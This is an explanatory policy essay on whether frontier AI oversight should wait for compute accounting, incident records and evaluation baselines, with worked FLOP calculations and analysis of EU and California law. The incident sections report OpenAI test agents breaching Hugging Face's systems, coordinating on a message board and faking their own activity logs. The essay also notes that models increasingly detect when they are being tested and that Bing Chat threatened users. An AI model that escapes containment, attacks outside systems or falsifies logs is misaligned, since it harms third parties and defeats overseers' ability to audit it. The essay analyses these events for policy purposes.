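# Should Frontier AI Oversight Wait for Compute Accounting, Incident Records and Evaluation Baselines?

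## What oversight needs to know

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model can write text and computer code, answer scientific questions and operate a computer, whereas older AI software usually did one job. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. It says criminals already use such systems for scams and cyberattacks, and it treats loss of human control and help with biological weapons as less certain risks that could be severe.

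Governments have started to write laws for the companies that build these models. Such a law has to define which developers and models it covers (scope). It may require developers to give information to a regulator or the public (disclosure) and to examine a model for dangerous abilities (testing). It may also forbid some releases or uses (limits). Somebody has to check compliance and impose penalties (enforcement).

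California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, would have used a model's cost and the amount of computation that went into it to determine whether the model was covered. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm, and would have needed a way to turn off models under their direct control. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen development.

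Oversight of frontier AI relies on information that somebody has to collect, and much of that work is at an early stage. Should governments get measurement systems working before they regulate, or build them while they regulate?

### Compute, incidents and baselines

Compute accounting, the rules and methods for counting the computation that goes into a model, determines who is covered. Training a model means running an enormous number of arithmetic steps on specialised chips. Engineers count these steps in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and a law can set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which its duties apply. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and a developer uses 0.9 × 10^26 on the initial training run and another 0.2 × 10^26 on refining the model afterwards. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the law covers the model only if the refinement counts. The chips perform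 the same work either way, so only an accounting rule can settle whether to include it. The example is fairly realistic, since Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from work after the initial training and from extra computation at the time of use.

An incident record is a systematic collection of reports of harm or near-harm involving AI systems, kept to show what has gone wrong. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, and users found that it sometimes turned aggressive and threatened them. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, complain that Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the technical and institutional choices behind it. Other developers could read about the episode in the news but not learn its cause. A record also has to show how often something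 happens. Bengio and colleagues find many documented cases of scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, but little systematic data on how common or serious they are.

Judging how dangerous a model is requires an evaluation baseline, which is a reference result such as the performance of unaided people or an earlier model. Suppose that novices with a model's help complete 40% of the steps in a difficult laboratory procedure. If novices with only a search engine complete 38%, the model has added almost nothing, but if they complete 10%, it has added a great deal. In 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The reliability of such a finding depends on how well developers know what novices can do without the model.

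The same difficulty arises with everyday flaws such as bias and making things up. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser point out that human advisers share these flaws, and ask what baseline people are using when they call AI weak. Even a good baseline would leave the "evaluation gap" that Bengio and colleagues describe, in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. They also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

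Enforcement uses all of these records. For example, a regulator can hardly fine a company for hiding an incident if nobody has defined what counts as one.

### Process rules and substantive rules

Some kinds of rules depend on these records more than others. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In their food example, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule. A requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule, under which a manufacturer may still sell very sugary cereal as long as the label gives the sugar content.

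Process rules for frontier AI include duties to register a model with the government, assess its risks and report the findings, document computing resources, and report serious incidents. All of these are among fifteen goals that Casper and colleagues set out for producing more evidence about AI. A ban on deploying certain models in certain ways, by contrast, is a substantive rule.

The line between process rules and substantive rules is not always clear. One of the fifteen goals is that developers document whether they have a procedure for shutting a system down. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, which comes close to a rule about what they may build. Similarly, a duty to run a test and report the score is a process rule, but it becomes substantive once the law forbids release above a certain score.

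The harm from a measurement error depends on whether the rule requires registration or bans release. If a faulty compute count puts a small company over the registration threshold, the company has to fill in forms that lawmakers never meant for it, but if the same count triggers a ban on release, the company loses a product. A count that is too low also does harm, because the regulator never hears of a model it should have examined.

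### Which comes first

Measuring first means that duties begin only once the data they rely on exist. Regulating in parallel means that duties begin while governments and developers are still building the data systems, and those duties often help to build them. A legislature can also pass rules with no plan for data at all.

Governments could take three approaches to a rule against releasing models that give novices substantial help towards a biological weapon. A government that measures first would pay for trials with and without the model, and write the prohibition only after evaluators agreed on a method and a baseline. A government that regulates in parallel might require developers to run such trials now and hand over the results, perhaps with a rough prohibition for the most alarming cases, and would refine the rule as results came in. A government with no plan for data would forbid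 "substantial help" without defining it. Each developer would then decide what the phrase meant, and the regulator would have no independent basis for disagreeing.

Lawmakers can choose for each duty whether to measure first, so a single statute can impose some duties immediately and delay others until the measurements exist. The choice is harder to state for some duties than for others. An incident record consists of reports, and a reporting duty is one way to get them, so it is odd to say that the duty should wait for the record. A government could still measure first by collecting voluntary reports until it knew what a useful report looked like.

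### The evidence dilemma and the dilemma of control

The abilities of general-purpose AI change quickly, but evidence about its effects on society takes time to gather and assess. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may adopt, and perhaps entrench, measures that are ineffective or harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed to risks in the meantime. Their report comes from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, and makes no policy recommendations.

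Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser use the first steam trains as an example of how early oversight can focus on the wrong risk. Authorities worried that passengers would die from lack of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, they write, and neglected the boilers, which exploded.

The evidence in AI is also uneven. Bengio and colleagues consider it robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. For risks from future abilities, it consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. Some of this gap would close with time, but not all, because developers have reasons to withhold important information. Even a careful synthesis omits the most recent evidence. Their report appeared in February 2026 and drew on evidence published before December 2025.

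David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, described a related problem, which he called the dilemma of control, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that while a technology is young enough to control, people know too little about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it, and that by the time those consequences are plain, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

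Collingridge's example was the car, and *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells it. In 1908 people could still have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Decades later the damage was obvious, but so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds a political cause: as a technology spreads, groups with an interest in it form and resist control.

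Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct, so that people can discover mistakes quickly and undo them at little expense. Croy objects that nobody can estimate early on what this would cost. In 1908, for example, nobody could have said what it would cost to monitor air pollution from cars, so nobody could have said how much correctability was worth paying for. The law review article is more optimistic about the record. In its account, regulators have often managed the risks of new technologies well where the mechanism of harm was familiar, as with pollutants from combustion, but diffuse, weakly defined technological capabilities are among the hard cases. General-purpose AI looks like one of those.

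The two dilemmas are easy to confuse, but they differ in what becomes hard to change. Collingridge worries that if society waits too long, the technology will become too difficult to change. Bengio and colleagues worry that acting early may lock in a bad rule. For them, the risk of waiting is that harm may happen in the meantime, and that risk would remain even if AI were as easy to change in ten years as it is today.

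Frontier AI also differs from Collingridge's car in how people learn about its effects. The car's effects become clear as people drive it, so regulators can learn them by waiting. Frontier AI keeps changing, and private companies hold much of the information about it, so waiting alone may not produce the evidence. That is why compute accounting, incident records and evaluation baselines matter so much. They cannot resolve Collingridge's other concern, though, because a regulator with excellent records may still lack the legal authority or political support to act on them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that the opportunity to establish effective AI governance may not stay open indefinitely.

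Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser reject the choice between regulating early but badly and waiting and risking harm, because it assumes that a government cannot revise its rules. They concede that in practice rules tend to persist even when new evidence suggests changing them, so the objection to regulating early still partly holds.

### From a measurement proposal to a dispute

Before frontier models had become a subject of legislation, Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) that governments needed the capacity to measure AI systems. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring as doing so continually to detect changes. In 2018 the Gender Shades project audited commercial face-analysis systems and found that they worked unevenly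 across genders and skin types. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant disparities between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted a continuous stream of such results in place of occasional audits.

Their proposal includes early versions of all three record systems. Governments would track how much computation went into AI research and who controlled the supply. They would also monitor cases of harm at national level, like those the AI Incident Database, then run by volunteers, had begun to record, and follow results on standard tests.

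The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, launched that database in 2020. Whittlestone and Clark advised starting with small pilot projects that served a clear policy need, because they feared a government would set up a measurement body with no connection to decision-makers.

Whittlestone and Clark assumed that governments would study commercially available systems and published research, and would not seek privileged access to company information. Casper and colleagues observe that developers have since become more selective about what they publish, so a government that wants the same information today may have to require it. Whittlestone and Clark did not say that regulation should wait. They expected their measurements to help, among other uses, with checking compliance with the EU's AI regulation, which was then still a proposal. They predicted that if governments lacked the capacity to make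 such measurements, companies would deploy systems that took policymakers by surprise, and "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking" would follow.

The order of the two tasks became a public dispute in 2024 over SB 1047. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill selected models by cost and computation instead of actual risk, and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He wrote that any Californian approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", but also that the state must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, so his message does not fully support either order. After the veto, he asked the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other researchers for an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024).

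Li also signed a statement from that September, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the terms used in the dispute. It argued that far-reaching policy needs strong evidence of the risks it addresses. Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that demanding too much evidence first can make the evidence harder to get.

The two groups wanted much of the same data. Bommasani and colleagues also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues said these proposals included no particular role for regulators. Researchers were still asking for such systems in August 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarizes points of agreement among AI researchers worldwide, urged policymakers to establish "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure"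 for frontier developers.

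## Compute accounting

European law already depends on compute accounting, although engineers have no standard method for it. Debates about compute often confuse this accounting with setting thresholds and tracking chips. Compute accounting measures how much computation went into training a model. A threshold is a legal decision that lawmakers can change without affecting any model's count. Chip tracking covers where specialised chips are, who owns or rents them, and perhaps what they are running. A government could know the location of every advanced chip and still not know how much computation went into any one model.

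Compute appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Outsiders can also check it without seeing a company's secrets, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by external experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Compute also rises with spending, so a threshold mainly affects developers with a lot of money. The study reproduces a plot of 231 language models in which those trained with more compute generally predict text better. The link is much weaker for individual skills, where the choice of training technique can matter more than the amount of compute.

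### Two ways to count

The architecture method starts from the design of the model. A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text that engineers have cut into tokens, or fragments of words. For each token the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For P parameters and D tokens, training compute C is therefore roughly:

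C ≈ 6 × P × D

Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The formula leaves out some computation, such as the extra operations needed to handle long texts, but the omitted amount is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%.

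The hardware method starts from the machines. It multiplies the number of chips (N), the length of the run in seconds (L), the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second (H) and the utilisation (U), which is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve:

C = N × L × H × U

Suppose the developer trained the same model on 16,000 chips for 30 days, or about 2.59 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, close to that of Nvidia's H100, and utilisation is 40%:

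C = 16,000 × (2.59 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

The two results agree well, but the second depends heavily on utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Utilisation is typically between 20% and 60% in language-model training, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish. The total is 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 60% utilisation but 8.3 × 10^24 at 20%, which is below the EU's main threshold of 10^25. The assumed utilisation can therefore determine whether the law's strictest duties apply.

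The developer can catch a wrong assumption by using both methods. At 20% utilisation, the 16,000 chips would process only about 7 trillion tokens in 30 days, and the developer knows that the model trained on 15 trillion. An outsider who knows only the number of chips and the dates cannot make this check.

Real estimates differ by more than the ones in this example. In 23 cases where developers had disclosed enough to use both methods, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues therefore want developers to report both and the regulator to use their geometric mean, the square root of their product. In the worked example, with utilisation at 20%, the geometric mean is about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model would still be covered. They also argue that precision matters less than it seems, because thresholds separate models that differ by factors of ten in compute.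 That is true of most models, but it doesn't help a company whose model is close to the threshold.

### The EU's two thresholds

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The company that puts such a model on the market must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

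The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. A model trained with more compute than this will normally count as general-purpose if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. That brings lighter duties, such as technical documentation and a public summary of the training data. The criterion is only indicative. For example, a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose. The guidelines do not bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

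The Commission chose a threshold of 10^23 FLOP after estimating the compute used to train eight models, most of them with between one and four billion parameters. A model with 3.8 billion parameters was below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one with 600 million was above it, at 1.3 × 10^23, because it had trained on about eleven times as much text. The Commission used the hardware method for an image model, and estimated about 10^23 FLOP from 200,000 chip-hours at an assumed utilisation of 50%. An assumption of 45% would have put the model just below the threshold.

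The lower threshold also changed during drafting. The consultation draft had proposed 10^22 FLOP, according to a comparison by the law firm Orrick (*EU Commission*, 2025). The Commission explains that its examples below 10^23 were research models from non-commercial groups, which it did not consider representative of the models the Act should cover.

Providers may use any estimation method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% and write down their assumptions. They must make the estimate before the main training run begins, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has met or will meet the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring the model's total compute throughout its life. In the worked case with 20% utilisation, the provider would estimate 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP. With a 30% margin, the true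 figure could be as high as 1.08 × 10^25, so an estimate that meets the Commission's standard could still miss a model that is above the threshold.

### What goes into the count

Both formulas depend on a prior decision about which computation to count toward the model. For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission tells providers to include, as a general rule, all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test that would include only computation that directly adjusts the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. The two approaches treat several techniques differently.

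| Technique | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data (training material that AI models generate) | Counts, including discarded samples, unless the data are public | Does not count if other developers could reuse the data |
| Distillation (training a "student" model on a "teacher" model's output) | The teacher's own training does not count | The teacher's own training does not count, but its work during the student's training can |
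| Failed runs and experiments | Do not count if only the lessons survive | Do not count |
| Reinforcement learning (rewarding a model's better attempts) | Non-public attempts count as synthetic data; training a separate reward model does not count | Attempts count if they depend on the model's current state |
| Mixture-of-experts models (only some parameters work on each token) | No separate rule; operations performed count | Only active parameters count |
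| Later modification | Counts towards the same model if the original provider does it; a one-third rule applies to other companies | Left open |

These decisions about what to count can change a total far more than a wrong utilisation figure. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. Leaving out the games would therefore omit more than 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues would clearly include them. Language models have also started to use a larger share of their compute after initial training. Erben and colleagues estimate that one refinement stage of Llama 3.1 405B took only about 1% as much compute as its initial training, whereas DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model after initial training.

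Training compute for a mixture-of-experts model should be calculated from the parameters used for each token, because the rest add no arithmetic. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters but uses 100 billion of them for each token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP, while counting all of them gives 9 × 10^25.

Compute accounting gets harder when a developer builds a model from older ones. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. They would count only the largest component, 10^25 FLOP, because they argue that combining models does not necessarily create new abilities. They admit that a developer could exploit this rule to hide computation. The Commission tells providers to include the compute used to train the weights (the parameter values) they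 combine, which seems to give 10^26 FLOP.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. In the worked case, that line is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of 1.8 × 10^25. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. A company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the model in the worked case would therefore become a provider only if it could not find out or estimate the original figure. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the line for now. According to Orrick, the final text makes clear that the rule applies only to other companies. Compute that the original developer uses to refine its own model counts towards that model's total.

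In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose seven principles for designing accounting rules. The principles are meant to make the rules harder to game, avoid discouraging companies from reducing risks, and let companies and jurisdictions apply the rules consistently. They take no position on where a threshold should be.

The aim that the EU's rules meet best is not discouraging safety work. The Commission excludes computation for evaluations and for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), so more testing does not move a developer closer to the threshold. But safety training does count. Erben and colleagues defend including it because techniques that make a model safer often also make it more capable, so exempting it would leave out relevant computation.

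Gaming is a bigger problem. A developer could reduce its count by publishing its synthetic data. It could also use 10^26 FLOP to train a teacher model that it never sells, then distil it into a student well below 10^25. The Commission partly addresses this by treating a model as being on the market if a company's internal use of it is essential to a product, but it is not clear whether using a teacher to train a student meets that description. The exclusion has a practical basis, since nobody knows how to calculate what share of a teacher's compute ends up in the student's abilities.

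Letting providers choose their own method makes reported compute totals less consistent. Two providers with identical models could honestly report different totals, and near the threshold only one of them might have to notify.

### Where the count is weakest

Inference is the work a trained model does when it answers a request. Developers can get better answers by letting a model reason at length, or by having it make many attempts and choosing among them, but counts of training compute leave out this work. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability which needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 in one that does more work at inference. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but the second model would be a factor of ten below the EU's main threshold. According to Ansari, the EU's threshold, the 2023 US reporting rule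 (since revoked) and the emerging British approach all leave out inference.

Adding inference to the total would not solve the problem. Inference compute grows with the number of customers, so a popular model of modest ability would eventually exceed any threshold. Compute per answer might be a better measure, but it can vary between requests, and the company that runs a model is not always the one that trained it. Ansari examines twenty ways to monitor, verify or control models in use and finds that fifteen already have some commercial technology behind them. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

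Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, which also weakens the count. On GSM8K, a standard test of mathematical reasoning, models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80%. Erben and colleagues cite work in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of the original compute. This result is narrow, and smaller models still seem less flexible across subjects than larger ones. Erben and colleagues saw no sign in 2025 that refining old models with little compute had completely broken the link between compute and ability.

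The right response to efficiency gains depends on what the threshold is for. A regulator who wants to catch every model with a certain level of ability should lower it as methods improve, while one who wants to catch the leading models should raise it, because training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, compute grows tenfold in about a year and a half. Erben and colleagues prefer the second aim and recommend raising the EU's main threshold to 10^26 FLOP, which the Commission has the power to do. They think the current threshold catches older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP, for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007, which would make it hard for a regulator to plan how many staff to hire.

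Closed models are those whose developers keep the inner workings private. To estimate compute, an outsider needs parameters and tokens for the architecture method, or chips, time and utilisation for the hardware method, and developers seldom publish either set. Erben and colleagues found that among the makers of new reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods or how it divided its compute. An outsider could try to work backwards from test scores, as Erben and colleagues suggest for spotting suspicious reports, but a surprisingly good score may mean either that the developer under-reported its compute or that it found a more efficient method.

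Regulators can check more than the public can, because the AI Act lets them demand documents. They could compare the two estimates with each other and with the energy the run consumed. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues would treat only a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. A developer could also pass this check by inventing consistent figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' own numbers and had no independent technical means of verifying them.

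Undeclared training runs are harder still, because there is no report to check. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, can help. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) uses "compute accounting" more narrowly, for estimates of how much computation a cloud customer has consumed. No single training run can use more than the customer's total. If a customer rents 3,000 of the chips in the worked case for 30 days, it can perform at most 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP even at full speed, so the cloud company can rule out a run above 10^25 without looking at the customer's work. With 16,000 chips the limit is 4.1 × 10^25, and someone would have to look more closely.

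This approach fails when a developer splits a run among several cloud companies or owns its data centres. Erben and colleagues also note that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe and that the AI Act gives regulators no clear authority to demand cloud records. They suggest protected channels for whistleblowers, which do not depend on access to the hardware.

### Tracking the chips

Chip tracking may not solve the problem of undeclared runs, even though a large run needs thousands of advanced chips in one or more data centres. Ansari reviewed twenty hardware-level mechanisms in April 2026 and rated how ready each one was. The deployable ones mostly use existing information or powers: cloud billing records, coarse monitoring of electricity use, trade data analysis, physical inspection, export controls and cloud companies' power to cut off customers. Software that recognises AI training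 from a data centre's activity has reached 95% accuracy, but only where customers cooperate. Nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to disguise their work.

Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registries and software-based location checks still need more engineering but no fundamental research. In a location check, a trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so if the reply arrives within one millisecond, the chip must be less than about 150 kilometres from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than a million dollars to set up and maintain over several years.

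A tamper-resistant on-chip meter that counts operations would help compute accounting most. It still needs research. Nvidia's H100 already has performance counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging and software can access them. Ansari reports an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a proper meter, and that it would take four more years to spread widely enough. Off-switches built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model are also at the research stage. Requiring several governments to approve a training run by joint digital signature is speculative.

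The law on chip location lags behind the technology. The US began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Ansari points out that these controls assume someone can verify where a chip goes after its sale and detect diversion through third countries, but do not provide the means to do so. His evidence about feasibility suggests that a legislature could require location checks fairly soon. Such a law would help with smuggling, but a regulator could not use it to determine whether a particular model had passed 10^25 FLOP.

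### Duties that the present count can support

Today's compute counts are well suited to triggering a duty to notify the regulator, because the figure is available before training and a mistaken notification does little harm. It is equally reasonable to require developers to record the estimate, the method and the assumptions, and these records would give regulators the data to improve the method.

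Regulators can also use the count to decide which models to examine more closely, provided that the decision can be corrected. The EU's system allows corrections in both directions. A provider whose model is above 10^25 FLOP can argue that it does not match the most advanced models, although the provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent. Erben and colleagues would use compute similarly, to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models for scrutiny.

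A FLOP count is not a good enough basis for banning the release of models above a threshold. In the worked case, the same model would be legal or illegal depending on whether somebody assumed 20% or 40% utilisation, and a competitor could avoid the ban by distilling a larger model or shifting work to inference. A ban also needs a reason to think that the model is dangerous, and even an accurate count doesn't provide one.

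## Incident records

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). California already required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a state official told legislators that the breach did not qualify.

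A compute count can help a regulator decide which models to watch, but the regulator needs incident records to learn what goes wrong with those models. The contents of these records depend on who has to report and what counts as an incident.

### Incidents, near misses, hazards and vulnerabilities

An incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm. The intrusion at Hugging Face was an incident because an outside company suffered a breach. A near miss is an event that could easily have caused harm but did not, either through luck or because somebody stepped in. The intrusion would have been a near miss if OpenAI had cut the agents off after they reached the internet but before they reached Hugging Face.

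A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm, whether or not anything has happened yet. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity to measure what the models could do. Running a capable model without those filters is a hazard even if the model never leaves its test environment. A vulnerability is a specific flaw that a person or an AI system can exploit, such as the previously unknown software flaw that let the agents out.

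The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, classifies events differently. It uses "AI hazard" for any event or circumstance, including a near miss, that could plausibly lead to an incident. Because definitions differ, two databases can have different totals for the same year and both be correct.

The choice also affects how early a regulator learns of a problem. A record that covers only incidents contains nothing until somebody has suffered harm. Near misses and hazards can give earlier warning, but usually only the developer knows about them.

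### Records built from news reports

Anyone can submit a news article or other public report to the AI Incident Database. Editors decide whether each submission describes a new incident or adds to one already recorded. The OECD's incident monitor relies more on automation. Its software searches news coverage from around the world and sorts the results into incidents and hazards.

Neither project needs legal powers, and both can include developers that no reporting law covers. But they can record an event only if somebody outside the company hears of it and thinks it worth writing about, so they will miss faults that a company fixes quietly. They will probably miss more in countries with little press coverage of technology. Their totals can also rise because journalists have become more interested in AI.

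Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, studied a copy of the AI Incident Database containing 1,365 incidents. They kept 480 from 2020 to 2026, after removing deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams, impersonation and copyright disputes. They describe these as a sample of "publicly visible AI governance failures", not a census of all the harm AI systems do.

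Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts brought 456 of the 480 incidents to light. The organisations' own monitoring detected only 24, or 5%. Companies may notice more than 5% of their failures, because a fault caught early seldom reaches the news. The database would contain few internal detections even if internal monitoring worked very well, and Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that it probably under-represents such cases.

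Mumtaz and colleagues also had software search the incident reports for signs that organisations had followed various rules. In 82.9% of the incidents they checked against the EU's rule on reporting serious incidents, they found no evidence of a formal report. This is weak evidence about compliance, because the rule did not yet apply when most of the incidents happened, and a company can file a confidential report without any journalist finding out. They say that their coding does not replace a legal judgment.

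Some of their other results may also reflect what outsiders can see. They found that 57.5% of incidents led to the recall, suspension or removal of a system, but only 9.4% of the reports contained evidence of continuous monitoring. A journalist can find out that a product was withdrawn much more easily than whether anyone inside the company was monitoring it.

Mumtaz and colleagues found at least partial compliance with the EU's monitoring rule in 87.5% of incidents that organisations detected themselves, against 5.3% of the rest. They warn that the first group is small and that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in general. A more basic problem is that they used the way an incident came to light as one of their two indicators of compliance, so internal detection raised an incident's score almost by definition. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much monitoring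 helps.

### What a rising count means

If a database receives 40 reports one year and 80 the next, AI may have done twice as much harm, or the harm may have stayed the same while people reported twice as much of it.

| | First year | Second year, if events doubled | Second year, if reporting doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 400 | 800 | 400 |
| Share reported | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Reports | 40 | 80 | 80 |

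The number of reports is the same in both versions of the second year, so the database alone cannot distinguish them. The amount of use adds another complication:

reports = amount of use × events per use × share reported

Suppose that agents carried out 100 million tasks in the first year and caused 400 harmful events, or 4 per million tasks. In the second year, they carried out 300 million tasks and caused 800 harmful events. The rate fell by a third, to about 2.7 per million, even though the number of harmful events doubled. Someone deciding whether to trust an agent with a task would want the rate, while a government planning for the consequences would also need the total.

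To calculate the incident rate, a regulator has to divide by a measure of how much the systems are used. For agents, the number of tasks or the hours they ran would work reasonably well, especially if developers reported different kinds of task separately. The measure has to include a developer's own use of its models, which the number of customers would miss. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a message board that agents were using during the Hugging Face episode, and about 700 joined the attack. All of them were running in an internal test.

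The share of events that get reported is harder to estimate. A voluntary system gives no way to do it, because nobody knows who didn't report. The regulator would need to make reporting mandatory, with a fixed definition of a reportable event, and have a way to check compliance. For example, an auditor could search a random sample of a developer's activity logs for events that meet the definition. If the auditor finds 50 and the developer had reported 10 of them, the reporting share is 20%, and 80 reports in total would suggest about 400 events.

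Audits of this kind work only if the logs are accurate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack and found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. An auditor who relied on those logs alone might have counted too few events.

Developers could also file a regular statement when they have nothing to report, so that the regulator could tell whether they had no incidents that quarter or failed to report them. If lawmakers widen the definition of an incident, the regulator should count incidents under both the old and new definitions for about a year. Otherwise the total will jump and nobody will know how much of the increase comes from the new definition.

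### California's reporting duty

Senate Bill 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, including the compute for later refinement. Whether a company has to report incidents under the law therefore depends on the same uncertain compute counts that determine its other duties.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

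- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

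A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

Under the first of these definitions, if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft unless someone was injured. Arnold and Llerena argue that model theft and loss of control should be reportable even when they have caused no harm.

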